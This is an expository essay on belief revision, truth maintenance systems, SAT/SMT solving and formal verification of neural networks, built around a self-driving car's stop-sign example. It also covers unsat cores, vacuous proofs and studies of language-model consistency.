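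This happens because AGM contraction keeps certain conditionals. Anyone who believes that Cleopatra had a daughter is committed to "if she had a child, she had a daughter". That conditional never helps to prove that she had a child, so every remainder contains it and contraction does not remove it. Adding back the belief that she had a child therefore also restores the belief that she had a daughter.

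Dropping recovery is hard as long as beliefs form a logically closed set, or belief set. The core-retainment postulate seems milder, since it only requires that every discarded belief contributed in some way to implying p, but on belief sets it implies recovery. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco have studied severe withdrawal, an operation that avoids recovery but makes unrelated beliefs depend on each other. For example, a scholar who believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but under severe withdrawal at least one of these changes is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes finding a plausible contraction of belief sets without recovery as an open problem.

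Sven Ove Hansson instead applied contraction to a belief base, which lists only the beliefs that a person holds independently of the others. When a person gives up those beliefs, they also lose anything that merely follows from them. The reader's base contains "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", because the novel stated both. Each implies that she had a child, so giving up that belief means removing both. No conditional remains that would restore them if "she had a child" is later added back.

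Two people with the same beliefs can therefore revise them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these beliefs independently, while Bob infers the second from the first and from his belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote in favour, but Bob expects her not to. Similarly, in a safety record, an engineer who learns that the car runs a different network can still believe that it answered "stop" if she saw it do so, but not if she inferred the answer from the verifier's proof.

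Belief bases also let people repair a contradiction after it has arisen. Under classical rules, the only contradictory belief set is the one containing every statement, which doesn't show what anyone believed before, whereas a contradictory base is still a particular list of statements. Hansson's consolidation makes that list consistent by contracting it by ⊥. In semi-revision, people add a new statement first and then restore consistency by removing either the new statement or some of the older ones. This suits the stop-sign case better than AGM revision, which always accepts new information, because the log entry might be false.

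### Tracing a conclusion to its premises

Repairing a base requires knowing which statements produced the contradiction. Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle pioneered in the late 1970s, are programs that record what each conclusion depends on. *A Model for Belief Revision* (Martins and Shapiro, 1988) distinguishes two ways of recording these dependencies.

Doyle's justification-based system stored each conclusion with the statements that directly produced it. In the stop-sign case, the record for "D(x) = stop" would list statement 3 and "N(x) = stop", and the record for "N(x) = stop" would list statements 1 and 2. The program would have to follow this chain to find the premises. Martins and Shapiro, and also Johan de Kleer, built assumption-based systems, which store the original premises with every conclusion, so the record for "D(x) = stop" would list statements 1, 2 and 3. This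 record works like an assumption set in Lemmon's proof layout, except that a program maintains it.

The difference matters when conclusions support each other. In Martins and Shapiro's example, the program starts from the premise that Fred is a man and infers that he is a person, and from this that he is human. Another rule lets it infer that he is a person because he is human. If someone then withdraws "Fred is a man", a justification-based system still lists "Fred is a person" and "Fred is human" as support for each other. Doyle's program dealt with this in two passes, first setting aside everything that depended on the withdrawn premise and then checking what it could derive again. An assumption-based system records that both conclusions came from "Fred is a man", so it ignores them for as long as that premise is out of use.

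Doyle's system also recorded when a conclusion depended on the absence of a belief. For example, a program could treat the log's timing as correct as long as it had no report of a clock fault, and drop that conclusion when one arrived.

A dependency record is misleading if it lists premises that the conclusion doesn't depend on. Classical proofs can pick up such premises by joining two statements and then separating them. Martins and Shapiro wanted their program to compute dependencies automatically, so they started from relevance logic, a family of systems that block this step. Their logic had rules of proof but did not yet define when its statements are true, so its soundness remained unproven.

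These systems were much better at finding the premises that might be at fault than at choosing which one to give up. Early programs usually undid the most recent decision. Stallman and Sussman proposed going back to a decision that had contributed to the contradiction, which is an improvement, but several decisions may have contributed. Martins and Shapiro wrote in 1988 that no system had yet addressed how to choose which premise to give up, although some researchers had made proposals.

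### A fifth statement about the stop sign

Suppose that the team investigating the stop sign finds another record:

5. According to the checksum record, the file in the car is not the verified network.

A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and two files with different checksums cannot be identical. Like the log entry, statement 5 depends on the record being right. It would be false if the record belonged to another car, or if someone had saved the same network again with a new date in the file, which would change the checksum but not the network.

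Statement 5 contradicts statement 3, so there are now two minimal conflict sets, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {3, 5}, called kernels in the theory of belief bases. Booth and Meyer explain that removing at least one statement from every kernel is necessary and sufficient to get rid of the unwanted conclusion, here ⊥. Raymond Reiter built his 1987 theory of diagnosing faulty equipment on the same principle. He called a set that shares at least one member with every conflict set a hitting set. Withdrawing the statements in a minimal hitting set resolves the contradiction without removing any statement unnecessarily. The stop-sign case has four minimal hitting sets.

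| Withdraw | Keep | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | The car runs a different network, which answered "go" |
| 1, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | The verifier reported a false proof, and the checksum record is wrong |
| 2, 5 | 1, 3, 4 | The image lies outside the proven range, and the checksum record is wrong |
| 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | The log and the checksum record are both wrong |

Anyone who keeps statement 3 has to reject statement 5 and still resolve the original conflict, so the other three repairs each give up two statements. The sets in the "Keep" column are the remainders from which partial meet contraction selects. No statement appears in every set, so a team that kept only the statements common to all the repairs would have to withdraw all five.

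Kernel contraction, the version of belief change that works directly on conflict sets, allows some repairs that are not minimal. For example, a team could withdraw statements 1 and 3 together, because each belongs to a conflict set. Partial meet contraction does not allow this, since statement 1 conflicts with nothing once statement 3 is withdrawn. This restriction comes from the relevance postulate, which Rocha and Wassermann, in *Postulates Here, Postulates Everywhere*, describe as the main alternative to recovery for belief bases. Relevance may be too strict for a safety team. If the developers installed the wrong file, they may also have run the verifier carelessly, which would give the team a reason to withdraw both statements.

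The two conflicts rule out nine of the thirty-two possible combinations of true and false. Of the remaining twenty-three, four are the minimal repairs, and the other nineteen make more statements false than necessary.

### Is the smallest repair the likeliest?

Withdrawing statement 3 alone is the smallest repair, and many people would find it the natural explanation. Whether it is also the likeliest depends on how often each kind of statement is false. Write pᵢ for the probability, before anyone notices a conflict, that statement i is false, and assume for now that the statements fail independently. Then:

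- P(only 3 is false) = p₃(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)
- P(only 2 and 5 are false) = p₂p₅(1 − p₁)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

When all the probabilities are small, we can simply compare p₃ with p₂ × p₅. If each statement has a 1% chance of being false, the single failure is about a hundred times as likely as the pair. But suppose the car accepts only files with a valid digital signature, so it runs the wrong network once in 100,000 cases. Suppose also that engineers pick the wrong reference photograph once in 20 cases, and that one checksum record in 100 is wrong. The pair then has a probability of about 1 in 2,000, which makes it roughly fifty times as likely as the single failure.

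The assumption of independence can fail too. If someone took both the log and the checksum record from the wrong car, that single mistake makes statements 4 and 5 both false. If this happens once in 500 investigations, the chance that both are false is at least 1 in 500, even if multiplying their separate error rates gives 1 in 10,000. The size of a repair is the number of statements it withdraws, which can differ from the number of things that went wrong. It also depends on how people wrote the statements. An engineer could split statement 2 into one claim about the reference photograph and another about the measured distance, or combine statements 1 and 2, without changing any fact about the car.

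The case for minimal change is that information is hard to come by. People usually had some reason to adopt a belief, as Booth and Meyer put it, so they should give it up only when they have to. This is a good reason not to discard the braking tests because of a dispute about a stop sign, but a much weaker reason to prefer one explanation of the dispute to another. Rocha and Wassermann report that the principle is undisputed in their field, but that there is no agreement on how to measure the size of a change.

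Changing too little can also lose information. After revising its beliefs once, a team needs a new ranking of possible worlds to deal with the next surprise. The simplest proposal, natural revision, moves the most plausible worlds in which the new information is true to the top and leaves the rest of the ranking as it was. Suppose a team learns that the log's clock runs late, and then learns that a mechanic has replaced the camera. The team had thought a new camera very unlikely, so those worlds were far down the ranking and the news about the clock did not reorder them. If worlds with a late clock and worlds with an accurate one were equally plausible there, the team now has no opinion about the clock, even though the camera has nothing to do with it. Booth and Meyer say that natural revision makes too few changes, and they discuss a stronger postulate that prevents this loss.

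Minimal repairs are probably most useful as a list of explanations to check. A good first check would be a fresh checksum taken directly from the car, because it would distinguish the repair that drops statement 3 from the three that keep it. Until the result is in, the team also has to consider the consequences of each mistake. If statement 3 is false, the car is driving with a network that nobody has verified, and taking the car off the road may be right even if that explanation is not the most likely one.

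### What people and language models give up

Renée Elio and Francis Jeffry Pelletier tested which premise people reject in *Belief Change as Propositional Update* (1997). They gave participants a conditional, a plain fact and the conclusion that follows from them, then said that the conclusion was false. Participants gave up the conditional more readily than the fact, especially when the problem was presented as a story rather than in symbols. In the stop-sign case, people following this pattern would doubt "if the car runs the verified network, it answers 'stop'" before they doubted the deployment record.

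Gärdenfors advises keeping general laws and giving up single facts. People who do roughly the opposite are not necessarily mistaken, since most everyday conditionals have exceptions. But a verifier's theorem is supposed to have none, so anyone who carries this habit over to formal proofs may blame the proof too quickly.

People also tend to look for an explanation of the conflict, which can require more than a minimal change. In *Reasoning from Inconsistency to Consistency* (2004), Philip Johnson-Laird, Vittorio Girotto and Paolo Legrenzi used problems such as a gun that does not fire although someone has pulled the trigger. Participants preferred explanations that gave both a cause and its effect, for example that someone had unloaded the gun and so there were no bullets in it. They rated such combinations as more probable than the cause or the effect alone, although a combination cannot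 be more probable than either of its parts. People's judgments about which repair is most likely are therefore not a safe substitute for evidence about how often each premise fails.

Language models also contradict themselves, particularly when asked several related questions. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) built 390 short case files on topics such as scheduling and access control. A model had to say whether each of several statements followed from the file, contradicted it, or could not be settled either way. The researchers translated the answers into logic and used a solver to check whether the answers and the file could all be true together.

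When a new answer caused a contradiction, the solver returned an unsat core, a subset of the answers that together contradicts the file. The model then received the core and proposed a repair. Among the repairs that worked, the method preferred those that withdrew the fewest earlier answers.

Across five models, the average share of question sets with consistent answers rose from 52% to 91%, while average accuracy on individual questions rose only from 77% to 81%. The large gain in consistency is to be expected, because the method enforces the property that the score measures. A model could get a perfect consistency score by answering "unknown" every time, because those answers can't contradict each other. Salla and colleagues report that the models did not do this, and that the share of "unknown" answers hardly changed.

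The unsat core contributed only a small part of the improvement. When the model tried again without the core, 88% of the question sets were consistent and accuracy was 79%. Making a model's answers consistent with each other is evidently a different task from making them correct. For DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, majority voting, which takes the most common of twenty answers to each question, gave 86% accuracy but left only 63% of the sets consistent. Repair gave 85% accuracy and 94% consistency.

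The exact figures may be somewhat unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 has a baseline accuracy of 80% in the main comparison but 68% in a lighter one that covers eight models. The paper also states that a solver verified all the labels, but it describes solver runs on only 50 of the 390 cases. All eight models date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may have different rates of contradiction.

The repair rule of Salla and colleagues protects earlier answers, whereas AGM revision always accepts the newest statement. Neither policy depends on which answer is more likely to be true. In one of the paper's examples, a model first answers that two meetings can overlap and later that the room's capacity is respected, although overlapping meetings would exceed it. The mistake is in the earlier answer, so the repair has to change that answer.

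## How do automated verifiers turn contradictions into results?

### Searching for a counterexample

To prove that a system meets its specification, a formal verifier assumes that the system violates it and tries to derive a contradiction. By design, a contradiction refutes that assumption, so the verifier doesn't have to choose which statement to reject. Salla and colleagues, by contrast, needed a rule for choosing which answer to change when a solver found that a language model's answers contradicted each other.

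For a neural network N, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, join the network's equations, the input condition and the negated output condition into one formula:

(y = N(x)) ∧ Φ(x) ∧ ¬Ψ(y)

A solver then looks for a permitted input x for which the network's output y violates the property. If the solver returns unsat, no such input exists, so the property holds. If it returns sat, it also returns the values of x and y, and x is a counterexample, such as a stop-sign image that the network mislabels.

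An unsat result is a proof by contradiction. The verifier assumes that some permitted input violates the property, derives a contradiction, and concludes that no such input exists, given the network's equations and the input condition. A sat result identifies a specific counterexample, which a classical existence proof need not do. Anyone can run the network on the returned image and see the wrong label. An unsat result has no equally quick check because it covers every permitted image.

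People can also get the query itself wrong. Ladner and colleagues explain that specification files in the annual verification competition describe counterexamples, so unsat means that the property holds. If a user misunderstands this and writes "the label is 'stop'" instead of "the label is not 'stop'", the solver could return sat for any network that classifies even one of the images correctly, and the user would mistake that image for a counterexample.

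### Clause learning

The simplest solvers, called SAT solvers, handle only variables that are true or false. Their input is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of its alternatives to hold. Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland developed the basic search method, DPLL, in the early 1960s. Modern solvers add conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from the 1990s that the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls a key idea in the field.

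An example uses three clauses about a car, in which a means "the car drives itself", b means "the camera is on" and c means "the lens heater is on".

- ¬a ∨ b: if the car drives itself, the camera is on.
- ¬a ∨ c: if the car drives itself, the lens heater is on.
- ¬b ∨ ¬c: the camera and the heater are not both on, because they share a power supply that can run only one of them.

A solver might proceed as follows:

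1. Decide. No clause forces a value yet, so the solver guesses that a is true.
2. Propagate. The first clause now requires b, and the second requires c.
3. Meet the conflict. With b and c both true, the third clause is false.
4. Resolve. The solver combines the third clause with the second, which had forced c, and gets ¬a ∨ ¬b. It combines this with the first clause, which had forced b, and gets ¬a.
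5. Backtrack. The solver adds ¬a to its list as a learned clause and erases the values of a, b and c. The learned clause then makes a false without another guess.

Step 4 uses the resolution rule. If one clause contains c and another contains ¬c, at least one of their remaining alternatives must hold, whichever value c has. When a is false, the first two clauses hold automatically, and the solver can satisfy the third by making b false. It then returns sat, meaning the clauses can all be true together, but in this solution the car never drives itself.

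The conflict in step 3 involved the three clauses and the guess. Logic would permit withdrawing any of the four, but a solver only ever retracts its guesses. Suppose an engineer adds a fourth clause, a, because the car is meant to drive itself. Propagation now reaches the same conflict before the solver has guessed anything, so it returns unsat. The engineer's best response may be to fit a larger power supply, which would make the third clause unnecessary, or to correct a typing error in one of the others. The solver has no way to determine which, because it treats every input clause as fixed. (If the input conditions already conflict with each other, it will return unsat for any property at all.)

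Choosing which guess to give up is much easier than choosing which belief to give up, because no evidence supports a guess and the solver can always make it again. Duong and colleagues note that learned clauses follow logically from the original formula, so adding them does not change the verdict. Giving up the wrong guess only wastes time, but a team that gives up the wrong belief can end up driving an unverified car.

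Clause learning also helps determine how far back the solver goes after a conflict. In an example from Duong and colleagues, the solver makes v₅ false in its third guess and v₁ true in its sixth, then reaches a conflict that depends only on those two. It learns the clause ¬v₁ ∨ v₅ and returns to the state after the third guess, where the new clause immediately makes v₁ false. This also erases the fourth and fifth guesses, although they had no part in the conflict. Stallman and Sussman's proposal for truth maintenance systems uses the same idea.

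### Unsat cores

After an unsat verdict, users often want to know which of their constraints conflict. A standard technique gives each constraint C a new variable s as a switch and replaces C with ¬s ∨ C, so that C applies only when s is true. The user asks the solver for a solution with every switch on, and the solver treats these switches, called assumption literals, as its first guesses. If they cannot all be on, conflict analysis produces a clause that contains only negated switches. For the five statements about the stop sign, this clause might be ¬s₃ ∨ ¬s₅, which makes statements 3 and 5 the unsat core.

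The switches turn fixed premises into assumptions that the solver can discharge, but the user still has to choose whether to withdraw statement 3 or statement 5.

An unsat core contains the constraints that one particular refutation used, and a refutation can use more than it needs. Suppose a draft traffic plan has four rules for the same street:

1. In rain, drive at 50 km/h or more.
2. In dry weather, drive at 50 km/h or more.
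3. Never exceed 40 km/h.
4. Never exceed 30 km/h.

The solver assumes rain and finds that rule 1 conflicts with rule 3. It then assumes dry weather and finds that rule 2 conflicts with rule 4. Its core contains all four rules, but either speed limit alone would have produced a conflict in both cases, so the minimal cores are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}.

To make a core minimal, a program can remove one constraint at a time and run the solver again. If the remaining constraints are still unsat, the constraint stays out. Otherwise it goes back in. This takes up to one run per constraint, which can be slow when each run takes hours. The result may not be the smallest core. If the program starts with all five stop-sign statements and removes statement 5 first, it ends with {1, 2, 3, 4}, even though {3, 5} is smaller.

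An unsatisfiable core also shows only one conflict, so finding a full repair requires either more solver runs or a hitting set for all the minimal conflicts.

### A network with two neurons

Verifying a neural network requires arithmetic as well as true-or-false variables. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine a SAT solver with a second program that handles a subject such as arithmetic. The SAT solver selects a combination of cases, and the second program checks whether any numbers fit it.

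Many networks use the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). When z is positive, a ReLU neuron is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Once a solver fixes each neuron as active or inactive, the whole network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, which linear programming can solve efficiently. However, n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states.

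Consider a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output:

- h₁ = ReLU(x)
- h₂ = ReLU(−x)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The input range is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the claim is that y ≤ 1. The claim is true because y is the absolute value of x. To prove it, a verifier adds the constraint y > 1 and tries to derive a contradiction.

The method that needs the least computation uses interval bounds. Since x and −x are both at most 1, so are h₁ and h₂, which means y is at most 2. This bound is correct but does not rule out y > 1. It leaves a possible counterexample with h₁ = 1, h₂ = 1 and y = 2, but h₁ = 1 needs x = 1 and h₂ = 1 needs x = −1. The counterexample is spurious, meaning that no input produces it. Interval bounds allow it because they treat h₁ and h₂ separately, although both depend on the same x.

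Splitting on the sign of x removes the problem.

| Case | h₁ | h₂ | y | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x | 0 | x | 1 |
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | −x | −x | 1 |

Both cases contradict y > 1, and together they cover every permitted input. The verifier returns unsat, and the claim holds.

### Withdrawing the claim or the approximation

The interval method is a relaxation, which means it replaces the exact behaviour of the network with a simpler set of possibilities that includes everything the network can do and some things it cannot. If this larger set contains no violation, the network has none. But a violation in the larger set may be one the network cannot produce.

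Some relaxations are tighter than others. Duong and colleagues compare intervals with zonotopes and polytopes, geometric shapes that can represent how quantities depend on each other. For x between −1 and 1, one common polytope puts a sloping upper limit on each neuron, h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these limits gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting. Tighter relaxations usually take longer to compute, and on larger networks they can still leave spurious counterexamples.

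Branch and bound combines relaxation with splitting. The verifier computes bounds, and if they do not settle the claim, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. It drops a case once the bounds rule out a violation and splits the others further. When every ReLU neuron in a case is fixed as active or inactive, nothing is left to approximate, so any remaining violation is real. In principle, the method therefore always reaches a verdict on a ReLU network, but it may run out of time first.

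Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement uses the spurious counterexample itself to decide what to change:

1. Try to prove the claim for the approximation. If this succeeds, the claim holds for the real system.
2. If it fails, take the counterexample and check whether the real system can produce it.
3. If it can, withdraw the claim.
4. If it cannot, withdraw the approximation, make a more precise one that excludes this counterexample, and start again.

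In the two-neuron network, step 2 produces its own contradiction, x = 1 and x = −1. This shows that the approximation caused the contradiction and that the sign of x is a good place to split. The verifier can check any approximation against the network's equations because they are part of its input. The team investigating the stop sign had no such test for choosing between the proof and the log.

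Neural network verifiers usually choose refinements in a simpler way. NeuralSAT, built by Duong and colleagues, estimates how much each possible split would tighten the output bounds and picks a promising one. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first runs the network on a fixed number of sample inputs to look for real counterexamples. According to Ladner and colleagues, it then tries a coarse approximation, a more precise one and finally an exact analysis where possible. If NNV reaches its time limit before it finds an answer, it has ruled out neither the claim nor the approximation, so the result is inconclusive and developers should not count it as a proof or a refutation.

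### Reluplex and Marabou

The two-neuron network also appears in an early paper on the subject. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, to handle ReLU. Their example asks whether the network can have an output between 0.5 and 1 when its input is between 0 and 1. (They describe the output as always identical to the input, but by the equations in the example this is true only when x is not negative.)

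Reluplex starts by setting everything to 0 and then repairs violations one at a time. The output is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 and also raises h₁ to 0.5 to keep the sum correct. But h₁ should equal ReLU(x), and x is still 0, so Reluplex raises x to 0.5. Every constraint now holds, and the answer is sat. Reluplex never has to split on whether a neuron is active. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues allowed five repairs of the same neuron before splitting on it. After they had split on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds often determined all the rest.

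Reluplex was tested on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, which can each be active or inactive, so checking every combination separately could mean up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Four general-purpose SMT solvers were tried on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours per query, and none answered more than two. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. Harder properties took much longer. One was about the score for "clear of conflict", the advice that no turn is needed, when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this property for 41 networks, which took more than four days in total, and timed out on the other four.

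Another property required that, in similar conditions, "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks, all real violations of the specification. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice. Accepting it meant dropping the requirement and keeping the networks. That may have been right, but the solver's result could not justify it, because a counterexample shows only that the network and the specification are inconsistent.

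Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed. Its developers added checks on the rounding error but stated that these did not guarantee soundness. Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex with its own linear programming engine, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), which describes a later version of the tool.

### NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT applies clause learning to neural networks. Each ReLU neuron gets a variable that is true if the neuron is active and false if it is inactive. The SAT part of the program guesses these variables, while linear programming and polytope bounds check whether any input fits the guesses. Duong and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with inputs −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2:

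- n₁ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1)
- n₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = −n₁ + n₂ − 1

The claim is that y ≤ 0, so the program looks for an input with y > 0.

1. The first bounds give y ≤ 1, so a violation is still possible. The program guesses that n₂ is inactive.
2. With n₂ = 0, y is at most −1. This contradicts y > 0, so the program learns that n₂ must be active and erases its guess.
3. If n₂ is active, x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1. This gives y ≤ 0.5, which still permits a violation, but it also makes n₁ at least 0.5. So n₁ must be active, and the program does not have to guess.
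4. Both neurons are now linear, and y = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3. Its largest value on the input range is −0.5, which contradicts y > 0. No guess remains to be withdrawn, so the program returns unsat.

Two neurons have four possible combinations of active and inactive, but the program needed only one guess. On larger problems, a learned clause can rule out combinations in parts of the search that the program has not reached yet, where ordinary branch and bound would have to refute them again. NeuralSAT also restarts from time to time, dropping its guesses but keeping the clauses it has learned. On one difficult set of problems, Duong and colleagues found that clause learning and restarts together increased the number of problems verified by 53%.

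Clause learning is only one of several things that make a verifier fast. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, uses branch and bound and computes its bounds on graphics processors. NeuralSAT, which uses clause learning, came fourth. The programs differ in many other ways, so their ranking is not a clean comparison of the two methods.

A verifier never has to split on a stable neuron, one that is either active for every permitted input or inactive for every permitted input. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) presents VeriStable, which adapts NeuralSAT's search to make use of this stability. To produce harder test problems, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University created Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable but the network still computes the same function. A property can therefore be harder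 to prove for one network than for another that computes the same function.

### Which networks can current tools verify?

Ladner and colleagues give results for networks of very different sizes and kinds.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Problems | Best result by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | All decided |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | All decided |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 200 reported proofs |
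| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 36 counterexamples, no proofs |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | All proven |

Reluplex sometimes needed days for the ACAS Xu networks, and three tools now solve every ACAS Xu problem within a limit of about two minutes per problem. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, by far the largest network in the table. Some of those properties allow changes to only one pixel, which leaves most of the network's behaviour nearly fixed.

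The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller than VGGNet16, but they are harder to bound tightly because they multiply varying quantities together and use functions that, unlike ReLU, don't divide into two linear cases. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, and the next best reported 123. The set is a weak test of whether such proofs are correct, because its designers had removed most images with known counterexamples.

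No tool proved any of Eraşcu and Postovan's 45 traffic-sign properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them, so those 36 are false and could not have been proved. Nearly all the weights in the networks are −1 or 1, so the networks take little compute to run, but evidently they are not easy to verify.

Language models are much harder still to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers a black-box verifier, which can run a model but not examine its internal calculations. To prove a property of all texts up to a given length, such a verifier may have to try every one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. The paper concludes that practical verification needs a set of inputs structured enough for a program to analyse without listing every member.

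Verifiers that analyze a network's internals can avoid listing every input, but *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verification is NP-hard, so no known method avoids very long running times in the worst case. Tools for large networks are therefore usually designed to run faster but return some inconclusive results. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different parts of a text, in the first two layers of GPT-2. That model has 124 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. The proofs cover only those layers, and only near particular inputs, so they do not establish what the complete model will write.

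The sentence classifiers in the table handle language another way. A separate model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small network then classifies. One of the two classifiers was trained on questions about whether a chatbot is human. For each sentence, the researchers generated variants with the same meaning and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier then had to prove that the network gives every point in the box the right label. Two tools decided all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662.

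These counterexamples are real violations of the specification, but the box only approximates the set of sentences with a given meaning, and many points in it may not correspond to any sentence. A verifier can refine its approximation of the network, but it cannot change the box, which is part of its input. The researchers would have to look for a sentence near each counterexample to find out whether the classifier or the box needs to change.

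## When does a proof succeed only because its premises conflict?

### Conflicting premises and triggers that never occur

A verifier reports that a property holds when no permitted input violates it, so it also reports this when no inputs are permitted. Suppose an engineer wants to verify the sign-recognition network on dim photographs, with an average brightness between 0.2 and 0.4, but swaps the limits by mistake. The brightness must now be at least 0.4 and at most 0.2, which is impossible. The solver searches for a permitted image that gets a label other than "stop", finds none, and returns unsat, so the verifier reports a proof. The verifier would also report a proof if the required label were "go" or if the network's weights were random.

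This is another case of explosion, and the verifier is working correctly. A useful proof by contradiction needs the negated property to derive ⊥. Here the premises alone are enough to derive ⊥, but the solver returns the same result.

A proof can also be empty when its premises are consistent. Take the requirement "whenever the camera reports a fault, the car brakes within a second", and suppose that the engineers' model of the car has no way for the camera to report a fault. The model still has possible runs, and the requirement holds in all of them, but only because the camera never reports a fault. The proof would still succeed if someone deleted the braking code. Ilan Beer and colleagues, who worked on hardware verification, called such a result vacuous. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi later extended the idea to any part of a property. Under their definition, a property that holds in a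 system holds vacuously if one could replace some part of it with anything and the property would still hold.

P stands for the premises, including the description of the system, and T → G for a requirement with trigger T. If no case satisfies the premises, P is unsatisfiable and every property is provable. If P is satisfiable but P ∧ T is not, the trigger is unreachable, and the empty proofs are limited to requirements that begin with T. Nobody intends to write unsatisfiable premises, but an unreachable trigger can be desirable, as when a car has an emergency routine for a fault that its design rules out.

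### Testing the premises without the claim

The most direct check is to run the solver on the premises without the property. If it returns sat, it also returns a case that satisfies the premises, such as a dim photograph. If it returns unsat, the premises conflict, and no proof from them supports the property until someone repairs them. The solver may also stop without an answer, which leaves open whether the premises conflict.

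Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, make this check part of what counts as a proof. They train language models to translate a question into constraints, send these to the SMT solver Z3, and correct the translation when the solver's answer exposes a mistake. For a context C and a claim c, the verdicts have these meanings:

| C alone | C and ¬c | C and c | Status of the claim |
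|---|---|---|---|
| unsat | – | – | None, because the context is inconsistent |
| sat | unsat | sat | Entailed |
| sat | sat | unsat | Contradicted |
| sat | sat | sat | Possible but not forced |

Any case that satisfies C makes c either true or false, so the table has no row in which C is satisfiable and both other queries return unsat. A team that skipped the first query can therefore still detect conflicting premises by testing the claim and its negation, because both return unsat only when the premises conflict.

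This test requires keeping the premises and negating only the conclusion, but it is easy to negate the whole result by mistake. The engineer with the swapped brightness limits can prove that every permitted image gets the label "stop" and also that every permitted image gets some other label, which exposes the error. The strict negation of the first result is "some permitted image gets another label". That is false when there are no permitted images, so testing it would not reveal the error.

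Neither check, as it stands, finds a trigger that never occurs. To find one, the engineer can add the trigger to the premises and run the solver again, or try to prove both "whenever the camera reports a fault, the car brakes" and "whenever the camera reports a fault, the car does not brake". If the premises are consistent and both proofs succeed, the camera never reports a fault.

To train their models, Ganguly and colleagues sampled many attempts from a teacher model. They used an attempt as a demonstration only if it had the right answer and at least one solver run that was executable, tied to the question, and not detectably vacuous. The accuracy of their smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, rose from 85.6% to 97.0% on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks. The share of problems it solved in all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%.

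The filter may have contributed little to this. On five harder benchmarks, a model trained without the checks for triviality and grounding solved 40.3% of the problems in all four attempts, compared with 40.9% for one trained with them. The checks may still be worth having because training raised the share of the small model's solver calls that returned unsat from 12% to 35%. The model now relies more often on unsat, the one result that conflicting premises also produce.

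Compilers can use the same pair of queries. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha, 2026) presents a compiler pass that removes run-time safety checks, such as the test that an array index lies within bounds, when a solver proves that they cannot fail. If a check can fail only on absurd inputs, the solver looks for a guard, a condition under which the program may run a copy of the loop without the checks. In a data compressor written in Julia, the guard requires the array length n to satisfy 0 < n < 2⁶², and no real machine could hold a longer array.

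A guard has to pass two queries. The first must show that the guard, the program's context and a failing check are unsatisfiable together, and the second that the guard and the context are satisfiable together. The condition "n < 0 and n > 0" would pass the first query and fail the second. If a compiler accepted it anyway, it would do little harm, because the program would always run the original loop with its checks. A safety team that relies on a vacuous proof has no such fallback.

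### Deriving False from the hypotheses

A solver can often find a photograph that meets a few numerical limits, but it usually can't construct an example when the premises describe an infinite sequence or an arbitrary function, as they often do in mathematics. The alternative is to try to derive a contradiction from the premises.

In Lean, a proof assistant, people write theorems and proofs in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. To test whether a theorem's hypotheses conflict, one can keep them, replace the conclusion with False, and look for a proof. A proof shows that they conflict, but a failed search doesn't show that they are consistent, because a conflict may be too hard to find.

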